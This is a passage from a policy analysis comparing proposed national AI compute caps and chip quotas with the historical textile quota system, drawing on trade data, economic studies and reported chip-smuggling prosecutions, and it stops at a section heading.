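In all these rules, one exporting country decides what others may have. Some researchers who worry about the dangers of very capable AI have proposed limits that countries would agree on and that would also apply to the United States. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model, and would require anyone who has a cluster with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility.

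These caps limit training runs and leave each country free to own any number of chips. They rely heavily on monitoring. At 40% of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so a country that expelled the inspectors could break the limit before other governments met to discuss it.

A ceiling on each country's stock of chips would give them more time. At the same efficiency, a country with 8,000 H100e would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a stock that small would also severely restrict the ordinary use of finished models, because training and running models use the same chips. Countries that already have millions of chips would have to give up or switch off nearly all of them, so such an agreement is much harder to reach than a limit on training alone.

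## The textile quota system and how far it compares

The textile quota system grew out of a dispute over Japanese cotton. In the early 1950s American mills were losing sales to Japanese blouses, velveteens and ginghams, and they asked their government for import quotas. The request was awkward because the United States was the main backer of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty behind most of the world's trade rules, and had argued loudly against protective quotas. Japan limited its own exports instead, under a five-year programme announced in January 1957 that capped its cotton textile shipments to the United States at 235 million square yards a year (Taylor, Cook and Schill, *The History and Current Status of the Multifiber Arrangement*, 1978).

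Total American imports of cotton textiles more than doubled between 1958 and 1960 all the same:

| Source (millions of square yards) | 1958 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 309 | 273 |
| Hong Kong | 68 | 290 |
| Portugal, Spain and Egypt | 3 | 182 |
| All countries | 492 | about 1,100 |

Even the Japanese figures are above the ceiling. The two governments may have counted differently, or some Japanese cloth may have reached America outside the programme. Trade totals also don't distinguish new production in Hong Kong or Portugal from Japanese goods shipped through those places.

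The United States asked Hong Kong to limit its textile exports as Japan had, and Hong Kong refused. Washington concluded that it needed an agreement with many countries at once. The first such agreements, in 1961 and 1962, covered only cotton, and exporters moved into polyester and other man-made fibres. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA) added those fibres and wool from 1974. Each extension closed a gap that exporters had already used. Finger and Harrison argue in *The MFA Paradox* that exports kept growing under the system because American officials enforced the letter of each agreement, which left exporters free to switch to new products and new supplier countries.

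### How a quota worked

GATT's *Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles* (1973), known as the MFA, set the terms on which an importing country could negotiate quotas with one supplier at a time, or impose them if talks failed. It contained no quotas itself. An imposed quota normally had to start no lower than the previous year's trade and grow by at least 6% a year. After Sweden dropped its quotas in 1991, six importers still had them: the European Community, the United States, Canada, Norway, Finland and Austria. Nearly all the quotas were on developing countries.

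The American part of the system is the best documented. Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott (2010), in *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles*, built a database from the reports that US officials used to monitor compliance. Between 1984 and 2004 the United States had agreements with 71 countries, 64 of which faced the strictest kind of limit. It negotiated these limits on 149 product categories, such as men's wool coats and cotton bedspreads.

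Officials converted everything into square metres of cloth so that they could add up goods as different as coats and bedspreads. A dozen pairs of women's cotton trousers counted as 14.9 square metres, and a dozen pairs of wool gloves as 1.8. This unit served much the same purpose as total processing performance (TPP) does for chips.

Exporting countries could move some quota between categories and between years. Under the 1973 text, a country could normally exceed its limit in one category by 7% if it gave up the same amount of cloth in another. It could also carry over unused quota from the previous year or borrow from the next, up to 10% in total, of which at most 5% could be borrowed. Individual agreements varied. In 1997 China could shift only 5% between categories and 3% between years, while Bangladesh could shift 7% and 11%.

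In 2002, for example, China's basic quota for duck, a heavy canvas, was 2.6 million square metres. China added 2% from the previous year's unused quota and 5% from another category, which brought the limit to about 2.8 million.

The exporting government ran the quota from day to day by issuing export licences to its own firms, and the importing country could refuse shipments above the agreed total. China's trade ministry auctioned a small share of its licences and gave out the rest mainly on past performance, including whether a firm had used at least 90% of its previous allocation. Hong Kong let firms trade their licences.

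Many quotas grew by less than the promised 6% a year. A confidential British government brief, *Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA)*, explains that the 1978 extension allowed "reasonable departures" from that rate, and that the European Community used these to cut some of Hong Kong's quotas below 1976 trade levels. American quotas on China grew by only 1% or 2% a year.

### A ten-year phase-out

In 1994 governments agreed to end the quotas over ten years as part of the deal that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Developing countries had badly wanted this promise. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (1994), importing countries had to remove quotas on products in four batches, measured by their share of 1990 import volume: 16% in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% at the start of 2005. Quotas still in force had to grow faster at each of the first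 three stages, so 6% annual growth became 7%, then 8.7%, then 11%.

Importing countries could choose which products to free from quotas first, and they chose the easiest ones. The American list began with goods such as tents and life jackets, which had never been under quota. Almost two thirds of the product codes on the list were not freed until 2005. Francois (2010), in *Comment on "China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA)"*, concludes that importing countries postponed the problem of Chinese competition instead of handling it in stages.

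China joined the WTO only in December 2001, so it did not benefit from the first two batches when other countries did. The United States lifted its quotas on China's first three batches together in January 2002, and on the fourth in January 2005, when it did so for everyone else. This timing is useful for research because it gives two dates on which many Chinese products suddenly became free of quotas.

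### Telling whether a quota binds

A quota of a million shirts makes no difference to a country that would have sold only 600,000. Economists therefore look first at the fill rate, which is a country's exports divided by its quota, adjusted for any borrowing and shifting. American studies usually treat a quota as binding if the fill rate is above 90%. The threshold is below 100% because some licences always end up with firms that can't use them.

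A low fill rate can make a quota look looser than it was. Some products came under two limits, one for their own category and one for a wider group. Hamilton (1990), in *Textiles Trade and the Developing Countries*, reports that Indian exporters could reach the wider limit while many of the category quotas were still unfilled.

The table gives some of Brambilla and colleagues' results for exports to the United States. The first column covers 1990 to 2004, and the others cover 1984 to 2004.

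| Exporter | Share of its product categories under strict limits | Overall fill rate | Share of its quotas that were binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 61% | 88% | 64% |
| Bangladesh | 20% | 88% | 81% |
| India | 22% | 87% | 65% |
| Hong Kong | 46% | 75% | 42% |
| South Korea | 53% | 63% | 30% |
| Turkey | 25% | 44% | 18% |
| Poland | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| Honduras | 4% | 25% | 0% |

Bangladesh and India filled their quotas about as fully as China did, but quotas covered far fewer of their products. China's quotas also stayed tight. The share that were binding hardly changed between 1985 and 2004, while in the rest of East and Southeast Asia it fell from 60% to under 20%.

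How strict a quota became depended mostly on how fast it grew relative to the exporter's economy. Francois compares the two growth rates. From 1994 to 2004, American clothing quotas on China grew by 41% and the Chinese economy by about 170%. Over the same period, Bangladesh's clothing quotas grew by 168% and its economy by 53%. A quota that rises every year can still become stricter if the economy grows faster, and a quota on AI chips would have to rise very quickly to avoid this.

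Licence prices offer a second test, since nobody pays for permission to export if there is plenty to go round. Economists often express the price as an equivalent tax:

tax equivalent = licence price ÷ (export price − licence price)

If a shirt sells for $10 and $2 of that pays for the licence, the quota works like a 25% tax on exports. Using Chinese licence prices from 1999 to 2004, Brambilla and colleagues found that quotas with a fill rate 10 percentage points higher tended to have a tax equivalent about 21% higher. The fill rate is therefore some guide to how tight a quota is, but a rough one for any single quota, because the fill rate and the year together accounted for only a fifth of the variation in tax equivalents.

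### What happened when the quotas ended

The most convincing test is to remove a quota and see what changes. Brambilla and colleagues matched their quota records to US import data and compared products where China's quota had been binding the year before with products where it hadn't.

In 2002 China's exports to the United States grew by 42% in the first batch of products and 32% in the second, most of which the quotas had barely affected. Exports in the third batch grew by 306%. In 2005 exports in the fourth batch grew by 271%, and by 330% in the products with binding quotas. For example, China's quota for cotton knit shirts was 2.5 million dozen in 2004, and it shipped 20.6 million dozen in 2005.

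These figures probably overstate what the quotas had been holding back, for a few reasons. One is that Chinese exports were soaring anyway. For the average product in the fourth batch, growth was 463% where the quota had been binding and 261% where it had not. If the second figure shows what would have happened without binding quotas, removing them left exports about 56% higher than they would otherwise have been, which is large but nothing like a fourfold increase. (This comparison may err in the other direction. A quota that is 85% full can still put firms off building new capacity, so some of the growth in the second group may also have come from the end of the quotas.)

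Chinese firms also had a reason to ship as much as they could in early 2005, because many expected new quotas based on recent trade. They were right. By the end of the year the United States had agreed new limits with China that ran until 2008, and the 2006 limit for cotton knit shirts was 20.8 million dozen, just above what China had shipped in 2005. The European Union also brought back quotas, which China filled by September 2005. This left $501 million worth of clothes stuck at European ports until the two sides agreed to raise the quotas.

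Evasion further complicates the figures. Some Chinese goods had been entering America under other countries' names. Once the quotas ended, their makers could label them honestly, so recorded exports from China would rise even if actual exports did not. Total imports from all countries avoid this problem, because a false label changes only which country a shirt is counted under. American imports of the fourth batch from all countries rose by 14% in 2005, while imports from everywhere except China fell by 2%. Some of the 14% would have come without any change in policy, but most of China's gain seems to have been extra trade.

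The losses elsewhere were small in total but widespread. In the products where China's quotas had been binding, average exports fell for 102 of 143 countries. Exports of the whole fourth batch fell by 24% from East Asia outside China and by 16% from sub-Saharan Africa, while South Asia's rose by 20%. The quotas had protected weaker exporters, as well as American mills, from Chinese competition, which is why some developing countries had tried to stop the final phase-out.

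### American prices in 2005

The evidence from prices is harder to dismiss. Harrigan and Barrows (*Testing the theory of trade policy*, 2009) treated the end of the quotas as a natural experiment, since the change was large and everyone knew the date in advance. They compared changes in US import prices after January 2005 between categories where quotas had been binding and categories where they hadn't. Prices of Chinese goods in the constrained categories fell by 38% in a year. Prices fell by less for other exporters, and hardly moved in the unconstrained categories. Part of the drop came from a shift towards lower-quality goods.

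Bernhofen, Upward and Wang (2016), in *Quantity Restrictions and Price Adjustment of Chinese Textile Exports to the U.S*, found something similar in customs data on individual Chinese exporters. They compared 98 products that lost a binding quota in 2005 with 374 that had no quota or a loose one. Prices fell by about 25% more in the first group, with estimates from 18% to 36% depending on the method. Less than a third of this difference came from firms cutting prices on products they already sold. The rest came mainly from new, cheaper exporters and products. They left out trading companies and every product on which the United States reimposed a quota during 2005. Those products probably included some of the most tightly restricted ones, which may be why their estimate is lower.

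Brambilla and colleagues found that average Chinese prices in the fourth batch fell by 41% where quotas had been binding and by 31% where they had not. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat prices that Harrigan and Barrows found in unconstrained categories. Brambilla and colleagues' average gives small and large products equal weight, which may explain some of the disagreement.

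Licence costs provide a rough check. Francois puts the tax equivalent of American quotas on Chinese clothing at 48% in 2004. Removing a 48% tax would cut the price by 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or about 32%, which falls between the two main estimates. An earlier version of the same research put the tax equivalent at about 110%, implying a price fall of 52%, so the later figure looks more believable. Quotas were also unusually tight in their last year because exporters could no longer borrow from the next year's allowance, though Chinese exporters had borrowed little before.

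The quotas therefore restrained the largest exporter despite decades of evasion. The 1973 text already had an article against shipping goods through third countries, and the British brief mentions goods from Hong Kong that entered Europe under false certificates of origin in 1978 and 1979. But if false papers had been cheap, safe and available to everyone, Chinese firms would not have paid for licences, and ending the quotas would not have cut prices by a quarter or more.

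### How chips differ from clothes

National compute quotas would share the basic structure of textile quotas. Each country has a ceiling in a common unit, trade below the ceiling is legal, and some countries use up their quota while others have plenty left. But the differences are large, and some would make evasion easier while others would make it harder.

Textile quotas limited what many producers could sell into a few markets, while compute quotas limit what a few producers can sell to many buyers, which makes the total supply of chips much easier to control. A clothing firm that ran out of quota could have its shirts sewn in another country, but a buyer who can't get Nvidia chips has few alternatives, and TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips. Control over where the chips end up is weaker than it was for textiles. American customs officers could inspect shirts under an American quota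 as they entered the United States, but chips under an American quota go to other countries, and their owners can resell them in places where American officials have no right to inspect them.

Foreign governments would also have less reason to help enforce compute quotas than they had with textile quotas. Textile-exporting countries administered their own quotas, and their firms often earned more per shirt because of them. A country under a compute quota gets fewer chips at higher prices, so its government has little to gain from catching people who import more than the quota allows. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to change this by offering larger quotas to governments that gave security assurances.

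Chips are far easier to count than clothes. China's 2004 quota for cotton trousers alone was 29 million pairs, and nobody could have tracked each one. The Diffusion Rule gave a typical country the equivalent of 49,900 H100s for three years, few enough to record each chip's serial number and check on the chip later. But the high price of chips also makes smuggling them more profitable. If a quota raises prices by 20%, evading it earns $1 on a $5 shirt and $6,800 on a $34,000 chip, so a chip smuggler can spend far more on forged paperwork. Overall, having fewer but more expensive items to track probably makes enforcement easier, but only if someone does the checking.

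The difference most damaging to a compute quota is that chips can be used from abroad. A shirt has to reach the person who wears it, but a developer can rent chips in another country and receive only the finished model.

Training a frontier model requires a great many chips in one place, so a few smuggled chips here and there add little to anyone's ability to train one. A smuggled shirt, by contrast, is as useful as a legal one whether it arrives alone or with a million others. Small-scale evasion that would have ruined a textile quota might therefore matter much less for a compute quota. But chips last for years, so small leaks add up, and a single large cluster that escaped the quota could defeat its purpose. Textile quotas, which existed to protect jobs, could tolerate quite a lot of leakage.

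Most of the evidence on chip evasion comes from something close to a ban on sales of the best chips to China, and a cap might produce less smuggling. In the hypothetical market described earlier, a quota of 60,000 chips raises the price by $20,000, while under a complete ban the keenest buyer would pay up to $50,000 above the world price for a smuggled chip. China's government also badly wants the chips and has no interest in helping American investigators, unlike the governments of most countries that a quota would cover. The estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power is therefore probably too high as a forecast for a country like Poland. It may be a better guide for countries that buyers in China could use as a route, since those buyers would still want chips. Smuggled chips are also easier to hide under a cap than under a ban, because they can sit in the same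 building as legal ones.

The size of the quotas also matters. Importers generally based textile quotas on past trade, so big exporters got big quotas, and even then Turkey used less than half of its allowance and Poland about an eighth. The Diffusion Rule gave India and Luxembourg the same compute quota. A uniform quota would leave some countries far short of what they needed and others with far more than they could use, giving buyers in the short countries a strong reason to order through the others.

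## Transshipment through countries with quota to spare

Goods often pass through a third country on their way to a buyer, usually legally. A container of Chinese shirts bound for New York might change ships in Macau without entering Macau's market (transit), or a Macau trader might buy the shirts and sell them on (re-export). In both cases the shirts were still Chinese and counted against China's textile quota. A Macau factory could also import Chinese cloth and sew the shirts there, which might be enough to make them products of Macau. Transshipment became illegal when finished Chinese shirts arrived in Macau, got Macau labels and entered the United States on Macau's quota.

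Chip smugglers lie about where the goods are going instead of where they came from. A Malaysian company can lawfully build servers around chips made in Taiwan, and a Singaporean distributor with the right licence can resell them abroad. The distributor breaks American law if it names a permitted customer in Malaysia and then sends restricted servers on to China without a licence.

### Chinese clothes with Macau labels

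By 1990, rising wages had made clothes from Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea more expensive, and buyers increasingly wanted Chinese ones. US quotas limited imports from China, but Macau, then a small Portuguese-run territory on China's southern coast, had quotas of its own. *Macao Attempts To Preserve US Textile Quotas; Fraud Claims Threaten Trade* (Bangsberg, 1990) reports that more than 40 Macau companies faced accusations of false labelling. The US Customs Service held back suspect shipments, including coarse cotton and wool knitwear, until the importers could prove that Macau factories had made them. The US government also threatened not to renew Macau's textile agreement when it expired on 1 January 1991.

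The threat to the agreement put honest Macau firms at risk along with the dishonest ones. Macau's government admitted nothing, but in November 1990 it promised to require advance licences for all textile exports and to punish false certificates of origin with fines or prison. It also prepared to send a delegation to Washington.

Macau was one of several suspected transshipment points. Ronald Sorini, the chief American textile negotiator, claimed "fairly firm" evidence of fraudulent shipments through Hong Kong, other Asian countries and Latin America, and the Philippines was investigating similar reports. Sorini saw no sign that the Chinese government was involved, and it had agreed in August to help with investigations. Most analysts Bangsberg cites thought any government would be rash to take part, since it could lose its own quota in the world's largest clothing import market.

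One side in a negotiation made these accusations, and it gave the number of firms, 40, but not the volume of goods. Each firm could have relabelled a few hundred sweaters or a few hundred thousand.

The end of the quotas gives a rough upper limit on relabelling, although for a much later period. Relabelled goods should have dropped out of other countries' figures in 2005, so the 24% fall that Brambilla and colleagues found in East Asia's exports outside China suggests that such goods had made up less than a quarter of what those countries seemed to be selling. The true share may have been much lower, because real factories in the region were losing orders to China at the same time. (Some relabelling may also have continued, since Washington brought back limits on some Chinese clothes during 2005.)

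### Comparing the records of two countries

Most international shipments leave two records, one where they depart and one where they arrive. Economists call the two sets of figures mirror data, because each should reflect the other. For goods going from country A to country B:

gap = imports from A that B records − exports to B that A records

If everyone reports honestly and in the same way, the gap between the exports one country records and the imports the other records should be close to zero. A trader who lies at only one of the borders creates a gap. Suppose a firm in country A declares $10 million of servers as cheap components when they leave, and its customer declares them correctly in country B. Country B then records $10 million of servers from country A, and country A records none going to B.

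Juniewicz applied this method for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

The restriction is American, and Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China. The importer therefore has much less to hide on arrival than the exporter had on departure, which is why a smuggler might tell Chinese customs the truth.

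Two seizures show how such a gap could arise. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers worth $13 million, declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October, also involving falsely described servers. Both shipments were bound for another Asian country, which neither report names. Together they were worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, though they came after the period it covers.

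Mirror data can also disagree for innocent reasons:

- **Shipping costs.** Import figures usually include freight and insurance, and export figures usually don't. For something as valuable as a server, this might add a few percent.
- **Timing.** A server that leaves Malaysia in late December 2023 may arrive in 2024. Over two years, this should matter little unless trade is growing very quickly.
- **Product codes.** Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out, about Taiwanese statistics, that one customs heading covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers. More detailed codes separate them, but officers in two countries may honestly choose different ones for the same machine.
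- **Indirect routes.** Import statistics often credit goods to the country that made them, while export statistics record the destination the exporter gives. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong distributor who then sells it to Shanghai, Malaysia can correctly record an export to Hong Kong and China a server from Malaysia.
- **Free zones.** Some countries leave goods out of their export figures if they only pass through a port or a duty-free warehouse.

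Shipping costs and timing differences are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. Indirect routes, free zones and product codes could each explain a lot. Malaysian records of large server exports to Hong Kong or Singapore would support the indirect-route explanation. A high average price per machine would point towards AI servers, because a server with eight advanced AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary one perhaps a few thousand.

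Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips only in 2025. Before then, traders had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs, though they might still have wanted to keep American investigators from finding the shipments in Malaysian records. A gap that opened after the permit rule would therefore be stronger evidence of smuggling than one that had existed all along.

Epoch AI describes the trade pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, which seems about right. If the whole $3.2 billion went on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case described below, it would have bought roughly 180,000 H100e. But the gap includes any honest differences in record-keeping and misses servers that traders misdescribed at both borders or sent by other routes, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security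 Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, mentions Chinese sellers who described relabelling chip shipments as tea or toys. If nobody corrected those labels on arrival, the chips would not appear as servers in either country's statistics.

Records of individual shipments give much smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its total is almost certainly far too low. The shipments do show that the route exists, without any assumption about how two countries record their trade.

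### The Supermicro and Earthmade cases

Most of the detailed evidence comes from American prosecutors. The largest case involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. They allege that the three conspired from around October 2023 to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

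Prosecutors say the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer but could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. American customs officers asked a similar question about Macau, which was whether its factories could knit as many sweaters as the territory exported. For servers, the question is whether the buyer has enough space and electricity to run them.

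According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the total got there.

Sun, one of the defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea does not establish how many servers reached China or that anyone else is guilty. Liaw still denied the charges at the time (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the March indictment did not charge Supermicro itself (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

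On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another defendant in the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes as a Chinese electronics executive. The announcement also alleged that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. These additions to the case are allegations so far.

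The EarthMade case is smaller and at an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced on 1 October that the FBI had arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a computer company near Los Angeles. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them. Prosecutors also say the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in the first ten months of 2024. Lui faces three counts, covering export controls, smuggling and money laundering, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

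In one of the alleged orders, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s if each server held eight, as is common.

Many smuggling attempts fail. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using supposed customers in Thailand. Another company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also fell through. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that 400 older A100 chips had reached China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that investigators had stopped two further shipments. The total value of attempted purchases would therefore overstate what reached China.

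### How much has reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates how much AI computing power was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, including undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, and similar to what xAI, a leading American developer, had. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

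Epoch AI estimates the quantity in two ways and then blends the results. The first starts from diversion, meaning chips that left legitimate sales channels. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine tenths of that. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed did. Taking the middle of each range reduces the total to about 190,000. Adjusting for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, reduces it further to roughly 150,000.

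The last and most important step is to divide by the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling has been detected, which turns 150,000 into 600,000, close to the median of 530,000 from its full simulation. Detection rates of 80% and 10% would give about 190,000 and 1.5 million, almost the same as the simulation's interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all the uncertainty in this method could therefore come from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

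Epoch AI bases its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit flows because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier sales. That seems reasonable for large companies that keep accounts, but less so for someone who carries a few chips in a suitcase. The assumed range is also a little unclear, since the main text gives 10% to 80% and a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

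The second method uses resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers of smuggled chips by the number each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. If 75 of them sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000 chips a year. The total would be about 183,000 if sellers handled 82% of the trade, Epoch AI's median assumption. But Epoch AI's range for one seller's annual sales is about 200 to 12,000 chips, and its range for the number of sellers in 2025 is 20 to 200. The method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

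The two methods give similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI's blended interval is also narrower than either original interval, because high draws from one method partly cancel low draws from the other. This is fair if the errors are unrelated, but the true uncertainty is wider if both methods are wrong for the same reason, such as exaggerated press reports.

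The new Supermicro indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. Its April 2026 estimate treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Supermicro case as separate. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers from the same scheme, the database double-counted them. Removing Megaspeed entirely would lower the result of the simplified calculation above from about 600,000 to 430,000. The Earthmade charges came too late for the database, and including them would raise the estimate. Those charges came about two years after the last alleged shipments, so more cases from 2025 will probably emerge.

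Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, using a model in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on, while cloud companies in third countries buy large quantities directly and pass on a portion. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added a simulation for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e.

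| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 780,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100e | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk, including the CNAS figure | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100e | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100e | 189,000 to 1.289 million |
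| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, which have roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The estimates are closer by number of chips, at 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

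ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale method builds on the CNAS model, so agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges.

Even so, all this evidence would be hard to explain if smuggling were trivial. ChinaTalk's figures imply that smuggled chips supply about a quarter of the computing power inside China, and Epoch AI's imply about a third. The chips' usefulness for training large models is less certain. Nvidia does not service smuggled systems, and ChinaTalk doubts whether other engineers can easily keep big clusters of them running.

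### What happens to the quotas

Transshipment changes the supply in two countries. Suppose India and Luxembourg each have a quota of 50,000 H100e. Indian buyers use all of theirs and want more, while buyers in Luxembourg need only 10,000. If traders order another 30,000 for Luxembourg and secretly send them to India, India ends up with 80,000. Luxembourg's records show 40,000, although it has only 10,000. If its own companies later want 20,000 more, only 10,000 will be left under the quota.

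The two countries together still have no more than 100,000 chips, so transshipment between countries with quotas can't push their combined total above the sum of the quotas. But it can bring in chips under quota that would otherwise have gone unused, and it sends them to a country whose own quota was supposed to keep them out. The more spare quota there is, the more chips can move this way.

A government could shrink the unused quotas to what each country needs. That would leave less for traders to divert, but any diversion would then leave local buyers with less than they need. Macau's honest clothing firms were in a similar position, since every Chinese sweater with a Macau label used up quota they could have used.

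This limit on the total applies only where there are quotas. Under the Diffusion Rule, a server diverted from an exempt ally such as Japan, from a small order or from a validated company would not have counted against any country's quota.

For chips bound for China, quotas on the countries along the way could have made large-scale smuggling harder. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e equals the full three-year quotas of 13 middle-tier countries. The Supermicro servers alone, at about 141,000 H100e, would have used nearly three of those quotas. One company in one country could not have bought that many under the ordinary quota, and would have had to gain validated status or spread its orders across several countries. Smugglers could do that, but they would need more front companies and false customers, which would give officials more chances to notice them.

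The licence requirements of November 2026 followed reports that linked China's supply of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. An official can now refuse a suspicious order, but there is no national ceiling to stop a series of orders that each look genuine.

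## Origin: which country a garment or a chip counts against

Every country quota needs a rule for deciding which country a product belongs to. The answer is easy for a sack of Brazilian coffee but harder for a shirt, because the cotton might be American, the cloth South Korean, the cutting done in Hong Kong and the sewing in China. Unless officials choose one of these countries, the shirt could count against several quotas or against none. The rule also determines which labels are false, so the Macau firms that relabelled Chinese sweaters broke the law only because the law still treated the sweaters as Chinese.

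The importing country normally wrote the rule of origin, the test that decides which country's quota a product counts against. Under the American test of "substantial transformation", a product came from the last country where substantial work had turned it into a new and different article. Weaving yarn into cloth was enough, but ironing or boxing a shirt was not. Cutting and sewing were harder to classify, since either could reasonably be the step that makes a shirt.

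### One shirt under two rules

Until 1996, US Customs generally chose cutting. A roll of cotton can become almost anything, but once a worker has cut it into sleeves, collars and fronts it can only become shirts. Simply sewing the pieces together did not usually change the origin, although complicated tailoring could. Congress changed the test in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994. From July 1996, most clothes came from the country where a factory assembled them. (Sweaters and other clothes knitted directly to shape came from the country of knitting.)

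Suppose a Hong Kong firm buys Korean cloth, cuts it in Hong Kong, and sends the pieces to China, where wages are lower, for sewing. The shirts then return to Hong Kong for ironing and packing before being shipped to New York. The old rule counted each shirt against Hong Kong's quota, and the new rule counted it against China's, although production had not changed. A shirt cut in China and sewn in Hong Kong would have switched from China's quota to Hong Kong's.

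If the firm made 10,000 dozen shirts a year like this, Hong Kong gained that much spare quota and China needed that much more. China's quotas were often full, so the firm might have had to buy a Chinese export licence, bring the sewing back to Hong Kong, or find a third country with spare quota. It could also have carried on as before and lied about where the shirts were sewn.

Sewing takes much more labour than cutting, so the new test more closely matched where most of the work was done. A firm could keep a few cutting tables in Hong Kong just for the quota, but keeping hundreds of sewing workers there was expensive.

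### The allegations about Hong Kong

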